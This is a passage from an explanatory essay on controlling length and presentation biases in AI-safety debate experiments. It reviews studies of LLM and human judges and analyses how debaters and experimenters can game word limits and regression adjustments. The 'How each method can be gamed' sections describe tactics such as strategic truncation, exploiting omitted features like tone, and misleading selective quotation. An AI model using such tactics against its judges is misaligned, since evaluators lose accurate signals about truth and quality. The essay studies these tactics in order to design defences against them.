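Regression also needs overlap, meaning enough debates with lengths close to those the researcher asks about. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the correct side's lead averages 40 words with a standard deviation of 30. If the leads follow a bell curve, the two sides come within ten words of each other in only about 44 of 400 debates. Accuracy estimated from those 44 alone would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. The regression is more precise because it also uses the other 356, assuming that the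 log-odds rise linearly with the lead.

That assumption can fail. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing the longer argument, whether it leads by 20 words or 60. If the correct debater always leads by 20 to 60 words, the size of the lead is unrelated to the verdict. The regression then estimates a β of zero and leaves accuracy at 73.1%, although accuracy would be 69.0% if the lengths were equal. Fitting a curve would not fix the estimate, because no debate in the data has a lead below 20 words.

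Dubois and colleagues tested how much of the effect of length their adjustment removes. They asked several models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible, and calculated win rates before and after adjustment.

| Model | Win rate, concise to detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
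| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |

Adjustment removed nearly all of the difference for Mixtral and about three quarters of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but for Claude 2.1 the difference only fell from 15 points to 12. The win rates are consistent with either of two explanations for what remains. Some of it may be an effect of length that the formula failed to capture, or Claude 2.1's detailed answers may really have been better than its concise ones.

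### Differences inside a word limit

A word limit changes the text itself, so the tighter it is, the less the researcher has to estimate afterwards. Khan and colleagues required 70 to 150 words per argument, so in a debate with one argument each, the debaters' word counts can differ by up to 80. With the same coefficients as before, the judge would be right 76.9% of the time if the correct debater wrote 80 words more, and 59.9% if the incorrect debater did. Over three rounds the difference could reach 240 words, and accuracy could range from 40.1% to 88.1%.

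Gaps that large will be rare, and gaps in opposite directions largely cancel out. If the two sides write the same amount on average, but the gap over a three-round debate has a standard deviation of 37 words, average accuracy would be 68.9% instead of 69.0%. A small but consistent difference changes accuracy more. If the correct side always writes ten words more per argument, its lead over three rounds is 30 words and accuracy rises to 72.1%. The difference in average length between correct and incorrect arguments therefore matters more than the width of the window.

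Even if a limit made every argument exactly 100 words long, the experiment would measure how well debate works with short arguments, and the result might not hold for long ones. Equal limits can also restrict one side more than the other. Suppose the correct debater needs two 35-word passages plus 40 words to connect them, or 110 words in total, while the incorrect debater needs only 60 words for a simple and plausible story. A 100-word limit would force the correct debater to cut part of its proof but wouldn't affect its opponent.

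Khan and colleagues tagged the causes of their human judges' errors and found reasons both for and against longer arguments. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct debater had not responded adequately to the opponent, and longer arguments leave more room to respond. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence, which is probably easier to do in a longer transcript. The researchers did not test whether changing the length would have prevented either kind of error.

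### Changing the presentation on purpose

Experiments avoid much of this confounding when the researcher, not the debater, decides which side gets the more persuasive presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one LLM accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both gave an opening account of the case, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges were people who had not read the story.

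The researchers first produced one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal by making it wordier, adding technical jargon, inserting logical fallacies, or arranging the information so that the judge would hold on to an early claim (anchoring). They made two versions of each rewrite for the side accusing the culprit and two for the side accusing the innocent suspect, which brought the total to 68 debates, including the four plain ones. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and received a bonus for picking the true culprit.

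Liu and colleagues estimated how often people chose a side when it had the manipulated speeches and how often they chose it when the opponent had them. The shift is half the difference between these two rates. Across all four techniques, it was 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The techniques appeared equally often on the true and false sides, so any advantage a side had from being true cannot explain the shift.

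The wordier speeches had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points. The confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the result is not significant even before correction for testing four techniques (p = 0.052, or 0.21 after correction). The experiment rules out confounding by the debater's ability, but it cannot separate the effect of extra words from the effect of extra evidence, because the researchers also gave the wordier side an additional supporting reason.

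The estimates for jargon (7.2 points) and fallacies (7.1 points) were also not individually significant. These versions kept the plain debate's plan of evidence and changed only how the debater expressed it. If these effects are real, neither a word limit nor a regression on length would remove them.

The 8.6 points are probably more than an ordinary debate would produce, because of how Liu and colleagues selected the manipulated debates. They tested each one on six LLM judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result therefore applies to techniques that had already worked on at least one LLM. It does not estimate the effect of typical wordiness, but it is still relevant to debaters that use best-of-N, whose arguments go through a similar selection.

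The other feature is that the opponent never replied to the rewritten argument. To keep everything else constant, the researchers reused the opponent's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or padding in the new version. This helps isolate the effect of presentation, but it removes the safeguard that debate is supposed to provide. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that presentation can sway judges even when an opponent has the opportunity to respond.

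These debates were also difficult. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or roughly half the time overall. A given change in log-odds changes a probability most near 50%, where 8.6 points correspond to about 0.35 in log-odds. In debates that judges get right 88% of the time, as in the main human study by Khan and colleagues, the same change in log-odds would raise accuracy by about three points or lower it by about four.

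Liu and colleagues fixed the speaking order within each story, so the difference between 63% and 41%, which they interpret as a strong preference for the first speaker, is also a difference between stories. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The first speaker won about 63% of the time in one pair and 59% in the other. That fits a preference for the first speaker, but it would also fit if the culprit happened to look guiltier in one pair and the innocent suspect in the other. Running each story in both orders would distinguish these explanations.

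Khan and colleagues controlled for position by having their LLM judges read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. This works because both debaters wrote at the same time, so a program can swap their arguments without changing a word. Length can't be controlled this way, because making an argument longer or shorter always changes its content.

Liu and colleagues also asked participants after the verdict whether either side had seemed biased. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but people who had already decided against a side may also have been more willing to call it biased. The order of the questions makes this hard to rule out.

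### Padding without evidence, and evidence without padding

An experiment can separate length from content by using pairs of texts that differ in only one of them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built two such sets to test LLMs as judges of chatbot responses. In 50 pairs, one response elaborated on the other at about 2.8 times the length but added no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In 25 other pairs, one response was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length, so the judge should prefer the longer one.

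Soumik's verbosity score for the padded pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. It runs from −1 to 1.

| Judge | Verbosity score on padded pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

On the truncated pairs, each of the five judges picked the complete response at least 88% of the time. A judge that always picks the longer text would also do well on this test, so the truncated pairs alone can't separate a preference for completeness from a preference for length. The padded pairs help to separate them. Claude Sonnet 4 chose longer responses when they were more complete but not when they contained filler, so it was not simply rewarding length. Llama and Gemini Pro often chose the longer response in both cases.

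With only 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that the shorter response won just six more times than the longer one, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter responses could be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to be explained that way. The experiment also used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write the padding, and its judges date from 2024 and 2025. Even so, the differences between judges are a good reason not to borrow a length coefficient from another experiment, because an adjustment suited to Llama would remove credit that Claude had given for content.

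Formatting had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama, for which the two were about equal. Soumik also made pairs with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. On the same scale, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.68 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time. Neither a word limit nor a regression that includes only length corrects for this preference. Debate researchers can easily remove it by using a program to strip the formatting from both sides' arguments before the judge reads them.

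Researchers could make the same kinds of pairs from debate transcripts. A program would add 40 words of filler to one side's argument in some transcripts and remove 40 words of evidence in others, and the judge would decide each debate again. If adding filler raises the longer side's log-odds of winning by 0.2, padding explains the longer side's advantage. If filler has no effect but removing evidence lowers a side's log-odds by 0.2, the advantage comes from evidence. An LLM judge can easily decide every version, but each version would need a different human judge, because people would remember the version they had already read.

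### Taking a length signal out of a reward model

Lower accuracy after adjustment doesn't prove that the adjustment removed something valuable. Work on reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, shows why. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of these models answers to school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length (both averaging about 170 to 180 words), plus a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). The researchers measured how often the model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

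Fein and colleagues then removed information about length from inside the model. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space, and calculates the score from that point. They found the average point for wordy correct answers and the average point for concise ones. The direction from one to the other represents length. For each new response, they subtracted the part of its position along this direction, then calculated the score as usual.

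| Reward model | Concise correct answers, before and after | Wordy correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, lost 37 points on wordy answers. But it had done no better than chance when answers were of similar length, so it could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its score of 83.7% came mostly from favoring longer answers, which happened to be the correct ones. The newer models scored wordy answers lower, probably because their developers had overcorrected when trying to train out a preference for length. Removing the length signal restored some of their lost accuracy, though the improvement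 for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be significant.

The same correction lowered accuracy in one model and raised it in others, and was justified in both cases. Concise answers showed this, because they measure how well each model does when length doesn't help. Debate researchers need a similar check. If accuracy falls from 73.1% to 69.0% after adjustment, they could use debates in which both sides actually wrote the same amount to tell which figure to believe.

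Fein and colleagues also wanted length to make no difference to scores when correctness stays the same, which still allows scores to correlate with length. On a general benchmark, the correction cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The increase makes sense if AllenAI-Llama-8B had been marking down long responses, some of which were better. In debates, too, some correlation between length and winning may remain after all bias is gone.

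The method has limits as a model for debate. It requires access to the judge's internal numbers, so it can't correct human verdicts. A concise solution to one of the mathematics problems can also be as complete as a wordy one, which isn't true of arguments in debates about stories. The set contained no wordy wrong answers, so the table doesn't measure how often one would beat a concise correct answer.

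### Randomising the word budget

A researcher can combine the two methods by setting an outer limit, assigning each debater a random budget within it, and adjusting only for the differences that remain. No study discussed here has used this design, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose each debater writes one argument, and a coin toss sets its budget at 80 or 120 words. Neither knows the other's budget. If both use their full budgets, the earlier coefficients would give the following results.

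| Correct debater's budget | Incorrect debater's budget | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 73.1% |
| 120 | 120 | 69.0% |
| 80 | 80 | 69.0% |
| 80 | 120 | 64.6% |

The coin toss is independent of the debaters' ability, the difficulty of the question and the strength of the argument a debater finds, so these factors differ between rows only by chance. The difference between 73.1% and 64.6% is therefore an effect of the budgets. The middle rows give accuracy with equal budgets directly, so the researcher does not have to extrapolate from unequal debates.

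In a real experiment, the middle rows might differ. If accuracy were higher when both sides had 120 words than when both had 80, the extra length would be helping judges pick the correct answer. An ordinary regression on the gap in length cannot detect this effect, because the gap is zero in both rows.

Randomisation identifies the effect of giving a debater a larger budget, including everything the debater does with it, but it doesn't separate padding from evidence. To separate them, the researcher could add a condition in which debaters have equal budgets and a program then adds 40 words of filler to one side at random. If a larger budget adds 0.20 to the log-odds and the filler adds 0.05, about three quarters of the budget's effect comes from what debaters choose to write. The researcher could also keep the quotation allowance the same for everyone, so that a larger budget would not let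 a debater quote more of the story.

The results would apply only to budgets between 80 and 120 words and to the debaters in the experiment. A larger budget will have a different effect on a model that fills the spare words with repetition than on one that looks for another quote. The number of rounds should also be fixed. If the judge decides when to stop, the budgets may affect how long the debate lasts, and comparing only debates of the same length would undo the randomisation.

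Debaters won't use their budgets exactly. Suppose the budgets are equal but the correct side writes ten more words per argument, so that it leads by 30 words over three rounds, and the judge's accuracy is 72.1%. This difference is not random, so estimating its effect from the same debates would bring back the old confounding. The researcher can get a better estimate of β from the randomised part of the experiment by dividing the effect of a larger budget, in log-odds, by the number of extra words debaters wrote because of it. If this gives 0.3 per 100 words instead of 0.5, the adjusted accuracy is 70.3% instead of 69.0%. This assumes that words a debater adds by habit affect the judge as much as words added because of a larger budget, which may not be true.

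A tight limit on length leaves less bias to correct, but also less variation for estimating the effect of length. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 73.1% and 64.6%, a researcher would need about 460 debates in each of the two unequal conditions. With budgets of 70 and 150 words, about 115 in each would be enough, because the expected difference doubles to 17 points. But those debates would be less equal, and therefore less useful for the main result. To avoid this problem, the researcher could use widely different budgets in a separate set of debates and equal budgets in the main experiment.

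### The three comparisons

When two different models or methods debate each other, ability is the main confounder, and a regression can't easily separate it from length. A length limit works better because it tests which debater makes the better case in the same space, which is usually what the researcher wants to know. A method that persuades only by fitting in more evidence will get little credit under a limit, so researchers should report the limit with the result. Randomly assigned length budgets would show whether the ranking changes when debaters have more room.

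When both debaters are copies of one model, the researcher wants to know how often the judge finds the truth. Length is most likely to be a mediator in this case, so adjusting for it is most likely to remove a real advantage. Raw accuracy under a length limit describes debates that a judge actually read, but part of it may depend on which side happens to write more. Reporting accuracy adjusted to equal length beside the raw figure shows how much the adjustment changes the result, provided that nobody presents the adjusted figure as the true one.

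The comparison of debate with consultancy is the hardest to correct afterwards. If everyone in Kenton and colleagues' experiments had used the full word allowance, every debate would have been twice as long as every consultancy, and no regression could have separated the effect of having an opponent from the effect of the extra text. Making the total lengths equal removes this confound. Running both protocols at 450 and at 900 words would also show whether debate's advantage depends on how much the judge reads. With either design, a verbosity bias in a consultancy would still favour only the consultant's answer.

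## How each method can be gamed

A debater selected or trained to win will tend to exploit whatever the length control doesn't cover. It can do this without intending to cheat, because selection keeps arguments that work, whatever the reason. An experimenter can also game length control by choosing the word limit or covariates that produce the more impressive result. Better rules for debaters don't stop an experimenter from making these choices after seeing the verdicts.

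### Making the most of a word limit

The simplest way to exploit a word limit is to use all of it. A best-of-N debater can do this without any instruction to write more. Suppose its valid drafts vary in length with a standard deviation of 15 words, and the preference model always picks the longest of 16. The chosen argument will average about 26 words more than a typical draft, or about 80 words more over three rounds. If 100 extra words add 0.5 to the log-odds, as in the earlier examples, the debater will beat an otherwise equal opponent about 60% of the time. This is an extreme case, because a real preference model also responds to content, and GPT-4-Turbo's arguments stayed near 100 words in Khan and colleagues' experiments. A narrower window of allowed lengths would shrink the possible gain.

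A word limit also doesn't cap the number of claims a debater can make. Suppose a debater with 100 words makes five false claims of 20 words each, and the opponent needs 40 words to refute each one because a refutation needs a quote. Under the same limit, the opponent can refute only two. Michael and colleagues think a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, but this only follows if the opponent had room to try. They tagged the honest debater for not responding to the other side in 21% of the human debates that judges got wrong. The tag doesn't show how many of these debaters had run out of room.

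Michael and colleagues also describe a problem that Barnes and Christiano encountered in earlier debates about physics. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with many steps that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step had failed. This was not a significant problem in the debates about stories. A tight length limit should make such arguments harder to write, since they need space, but it also encourages debaters to string together short assertions. One remedy is to let the judge choose which claim a debater must answer next.

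Debaters can also try to win through tone or jargon, which a word count doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that jargon sways human judges, though the effect was not significant on its own.

A debater can still mislead a judge with verified quotes. The quote checker confirms only that the words appear in the story, and the preference model in Khan and colleagues' experiments had no access to the story. It could not distinguish a representative passage from one that misleads out of context, so it would choose the misleading one whenever that sounded better. In consultancy, selective quotation was evidently much more effective than bluffing at deceiving judges. Withheld evidence contributed to most of their wrong verdicts, while only 14% of those verdicts involved accepting a wrong answer without any plausible evidence.

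Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters repeated themselves more often. The number of verified quotes is a poor measure of honesty, because quoting also helps a debater on the wrong side, though a debater that wins by quoting the story at least gives the judge real evidence.

### What selection did under the cap

Best-of-N, a mild form of optimisation, shows what happens when debaters compete to persuade under a fixed length limit. In Khan and colleagues' version, GPT-4-Turbo rates each draft beside a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong", so selection favours drafts that sound convincing before a real opponent has replied.

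The table shows win rates for debaters that chose from more drafts against copies of the same model that chose from fewer or submitted a single draft. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters swapped answers.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts against 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 4 drafts against 1 | 62.1% | 63.5% | 59.2% |
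| Claude 2.1, 4 drafts against 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 drafts against 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts against 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

All these debaters wrote within the 70–150 word limit, and choosing among several drafts still made most of them more persuasive. The gain stopped at 16 drafts for GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues suspect that the setting they used for 32 drafts made the arguments too varied.

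In the first match, selection helped most when the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which had also chosen the drafts. Some of the gain may come from preferences specific to that model. But the gap between judges may also arise because weaker judges distinguish less sharply between good and bad arguments, which would pull their figures towards 50%. The other two judges had no part in the selection and still preferred the selected arguments, so the gain can't come entirely from tricks that work only on GPT-4-Turbo.

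When copies of the same model debated each other, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, but in consultancy it fell as the consultants became more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo experts choosing from 16 drafts, the best LLM judge was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy, and 48% with no expert.

Part of the fall in consultancy accuracy comes from how accuracy is calculated. Suppose a judge accepts the answers of 85% of correct consultants and 45% of incorrect ones. The judge is then right about 85% of the correct consultants and 55% of the incorrect ones, for an average accuracy of 70%. If selection raises the acceptance rates to 90% and 65%, accuracy drops to 62.5%, although both consultants have become more persuasive. A consultant who could persuade the judge of anything would win every session and leave accuracy at 50%. Khan and colleagues included this theoretical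 endpoint when they fitted the line in their chart, so its slope partly reflects an assumption.

In their experiments, incorrect consultants gained more from selection than correct ones. They suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, which leaves more room to improve when arguing for incorrect ones.

In a debate, much of the extra persuasiveness cancels out because both sides gain it. Suppose the log-odds of a correct verdict are 0.8, so the judge is right 69.0% of the time. If selection adds 0.5 to the persuasive force of both sides, accuracy doesn't change. If it adds 0.6 on the correct side and 0.4 on the incorrect side, the log-odds rise to 1.0 and accuracy to 73.1%. More persuasion helps the judge as long as the correct side gains more, and the opponent makes that more likely by answering false claims and supplying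 missing quotes. Greater persuasiveness within a word limit is therefore not always a sign of gaming.

The results with human judges are similar but less precise. In the study by Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judge accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither change was statistically significant. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were less accurate when weaker models replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters.

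That experiment also showed a limit of the Elo ratings. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts was rated 141, Claude 2.1 with 4 drafts 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts −60. People judged the debates of the last two about equally well, despite the 139-point gap. The ratings came from LLM judges, which evidently respond to some things that people don't. A developer who selects arguments with an LLM may be selecting partly for qualities that have no effect on human judges or that make their judgments worse.

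I would not extend the result for debate to much stronger optimisation. Choosing among 16 drafts selects the best of what a model already tends to write, while training can produce strategies it would almost never have tried. Michael and colleagues warn that there may be effective dishonest strategies their debaters never found. Khan and colleagues used models whose training had inclined them towards honesty.

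### Playing to a known formula

Under a statistical adjustment, the debater may write at any length, and the formula determines how much that length affects the score. The crudest way to game it is to ask a model for more detail, as Dubois and colleagues did when they tested AlpacaEval's adjustment. A developer who wants a higher score will care most about how much the score rises compared with the normal prompt.

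| Model | Win rate, normal to detailed | Adjusted win rate, normal to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 50.0% to 64.3% | 50.0% to 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% to 24.4% | 25.3% to 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% to 23.2% | 30.2% to 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% to 24.6% | 23.7% to 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% to 12.8% | 19.3% to 22.0% |

The adjustment removed nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's gain but less than half of Claude 2.1's. When asked for detail, Claude 2.1 had an adjusted score of 30.3%, just above GPT-4's 30.2% with the normal prompt. One sentence in the prompt closed a five-point gap in adjusted scores, which means the adjustment can be gamed unless the detailed answers were really better.

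The adjustment formula could be gamed by shortening answers selectively. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of this shortened set was 3.7%, but a regression without safeguards adjusted it to 25.9%. Asking for concise answers across the board lowered every model's adjusted win rate.

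A debater can game statistical adjustment by writing very little in the debates it expects to lose. Suppose it expects to lose 70 debates out of 100, submits only ten words in each of them, and loses them all. In the other 30, it writes as much as its opponent and wins 20. Its raw win rate is 20%. Because it wins two thirds of the debates at equal length and none of those in which it writes far less, the regression attributes the 70 losses to length and gives an adjusted win rate of 67%.

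To counter this, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty for a large length coefficient (regularisation), so that the regression attributes poor results first to the quality of the model and only then to length. The penalty cut the score of the truncated answers from 25.9% to 12.2% and had almost no effect on honest models. But 12.2% is still more than three times the raw figure. Truncation gained far more, 40.8 points, under the simpler method of averaging win rates for longer and shorter answers, because the few intact answers could dominate one of the two groups. Dividing the win rate by a function of length limited the gain to 3.6 points.

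AlpacaEval is vulnerable to this attack because it estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, from answers that the model's developer controls. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimate one coefficient from the votes on all chatbots, so a single developer could hardly change it. Debate researchers can also combine the methods by adding a minimum length, which would protect both the regression and the judge by stopping a debater from submitting ten-word arguments in debates it has no hope of winning.

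A debater can also game an adjustment that uses a shared length coefficient by cutting filler. The coefficient describes the average effect of extra words, and a particular debater's filler may have a much smaller effect. Suppose the formula assumes that every 100 words add 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, but this debater's filler adds only 0.1. Cutting 60 words of filler lowers its log-odds with the judge by 0.06, and the adjustment then adds 0.30. Against an equal opponent, its adjusted win rate rises from 50% to 56%, although the judge has become slightly less likely to choose it.

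The most general way to game a statistical adjustment is to change features that the formula omits. Suppose a developer can raise a debater's log-odds by 0.30 either with 60 more words or with a more confident tone. If the formula includes length but not tone, the extra words add nothing to the adjusted score, while the confident tone raises it from 50% to 57%. Adjusting for length therefore gives a developer who knows the formula more reason to exploit the judge's existing bias toward a confident tone.

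Chatbot Arena's history fits this pattern. Its first version of style control did not adjust for tone. Arena later added controls for emojis and sentiment because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. This lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena left formatting out of the regression, so the effect was not due only to how cheerful answers are formatted.

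None of this proves that developers set out to evade style control. Users may like friendly chatbots, and developers would then have trained for friendliness under any ranking method. Arena also warns that positive answers may tend to be better, in which case adjusting for positivity removes some deserved credit. But whatever the developer's motive, a model gains in the ranking from a feature that the adjustment omits.

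*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that even constant outputs, unrelated to the instructions, have earned high length-controlled win rates.

### Which kind of gaming leaves a trace

A program can count words to detect when a debater exceeds a hard limit. The experimenter can then reject the argument, shorten it, or declare the debate lost. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, uses the strictest of these penalties. It adds a word limit to AlpacaEval's instructions, and any response that exceeds it loses automatically.

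Many models broke the limit, and because doing so meant an automatic loss, the ranking partly measured compliance. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of the instructions and won 29.2% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it on only 10.2% and won 38.5%. The benchmark reports both figures, so readers can see this effect and calculate that GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% of the comparisons in which it kept to the limit, and Llama about 43%. The instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo complied may have been easier, so these percentages don't establish which model writes better short answers.

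If a debater exploits a covariate that the regression omits, the adjusted score doesn't show it. For example, a debater that wins through a more confident tone can have the same adjusted win rate as one that wins through better evidence. To tell them apart, the researcher has to suspect that tone matters, measure it, and fit the model again with tone included.

This advantage of limits applies only to what the limit counts. A debater can stay within 150 words and still use a confident tone or a misleading quote, and the limit makes these no easier to detect than a regression would. A debater can also evade a word limit by joining words with slashes if the program splits text only at spaces. A character limit would prevent this.

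A flawed adjustment is much easier to fix than a bad word limit. A researcher can add a covariate later and re-analyse the old data, as Arena did with tone and emojis, and Li and colleagues released votes and code so that other people could try alternatives. Changing a word limit requires new debates, because shortening old arguments would disrupt the replies to them, and nobody can know what a debater would have written with more room.

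Re-analysis requires complete transcripts and enough variation in the new feature, and it corrects only the score. A late correction can be nearly as good as an early one for a ranking, but it may come too late for training. If a developer has already used adjusted verdicts as rewards, the debater has learned to exploit tone, and a better formula won't undo that. A limit that immediately rejects bad arguments is therefore more valuable in training. Each later addition to the formula also gives the experimenter another choice that could affect the result.

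### Choices that flatter the result

Suppose an experimenter tries five word limits on 100 debates each, and the judge's true accuracy is 70% under all of them. The best of the five results will still average about 75% by chance. An experimenter who reports only that result, from the same questions used to choose the limit, will claim a gain of five points that doesn't exist. On new questions, the expected accuracy under that limit is 70%.

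Khan and colleagues took several precautions against this. They chose prompts by debaters' win rate, which requires no answer key, and used separate questions to rate debaters and to measure judge accuracy. Their main human study used questions that had not appeared in the smaller, earlier experiments. They narrowed a pool of 30 human judges to 21 by how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions, not by their accuracy on the hard questions.

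Tuning a debate setup for judge accuracy is dangerous. In one case, giving the incorrect debater advice on deception raised accuracy, usually because the debater admitted to defending the wrong answer. A debater that always confesses would give the judge 100% accuracy, but only because the experimenter had told it which side was wrong. A word limit could also make debate look more effective than it is if it happened to be too tight for a plausible false story, and an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would prefer that limit.

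An experimenter can also widen the gap between debate and consultancy by using more drafts in both, since selecting among drafts raises accuracy in debate and lowers it in consultancy. In one of their smaller experiments, Khan and colleagues gave consultants 16 drafts and debaters 4 drafts with critique-and-refinement, so the difference in optimisation probably affected the comparison. Their main study used 16 drafts for everyone, which is fairer, but the size of debate's advantage still depends on the number of drafts. Results at 1, 4 and 16 drafts would be more informative.

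Statistical adjustment lets the researcher make many more choices with almost no effort. Four style features give 16 possible regressions, counting the one with no features. The researcher can also measure length as a plain difference or as a proportion, and include all questions or only hard ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". In their results for hard prompts, style control brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet level with the leader and lifted Llama 3.1 405B to third place. A researcher who favours one model could find a defensible reason to choose the regression that ranks it highest.

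Small choices matter most when a result is close to the threshold for statistical significance. Michael and colleagues found debate more accurate than consultancy with a p-value of 0.04, from 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They collected data from February to August 2023, while still developing the design. Consultancy began only in June, and the group of debaters changed during the study. They disclose this and check their results with partial controls. If judges improved with practice, the late start would have favoured consultancy, so it does not obviously explain debate's lead.

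The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before collecting verdicts. The plan fixes the word limit, how overlong arguments are handled, the number of drafts and debates, the covariates and the form of the regression. Researchers can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones came after the results. If the researchers don't know which features of style will vary, the plan can let them choose covariates from the transcripts without seeing the verdicts. They could also commit to reporting all 16 regressions, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one of them.

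When outside developers supply the debaters, publishing the plan early lets them see which features the formula omits. Researchers can prevent this by filing a sealed, dated copy of the plan and opening it once the debaters are final. If the researchers build the debaters themselves, they can finish training and selecting them before choosing the covariates, and avoid using the adjusted score in either step.
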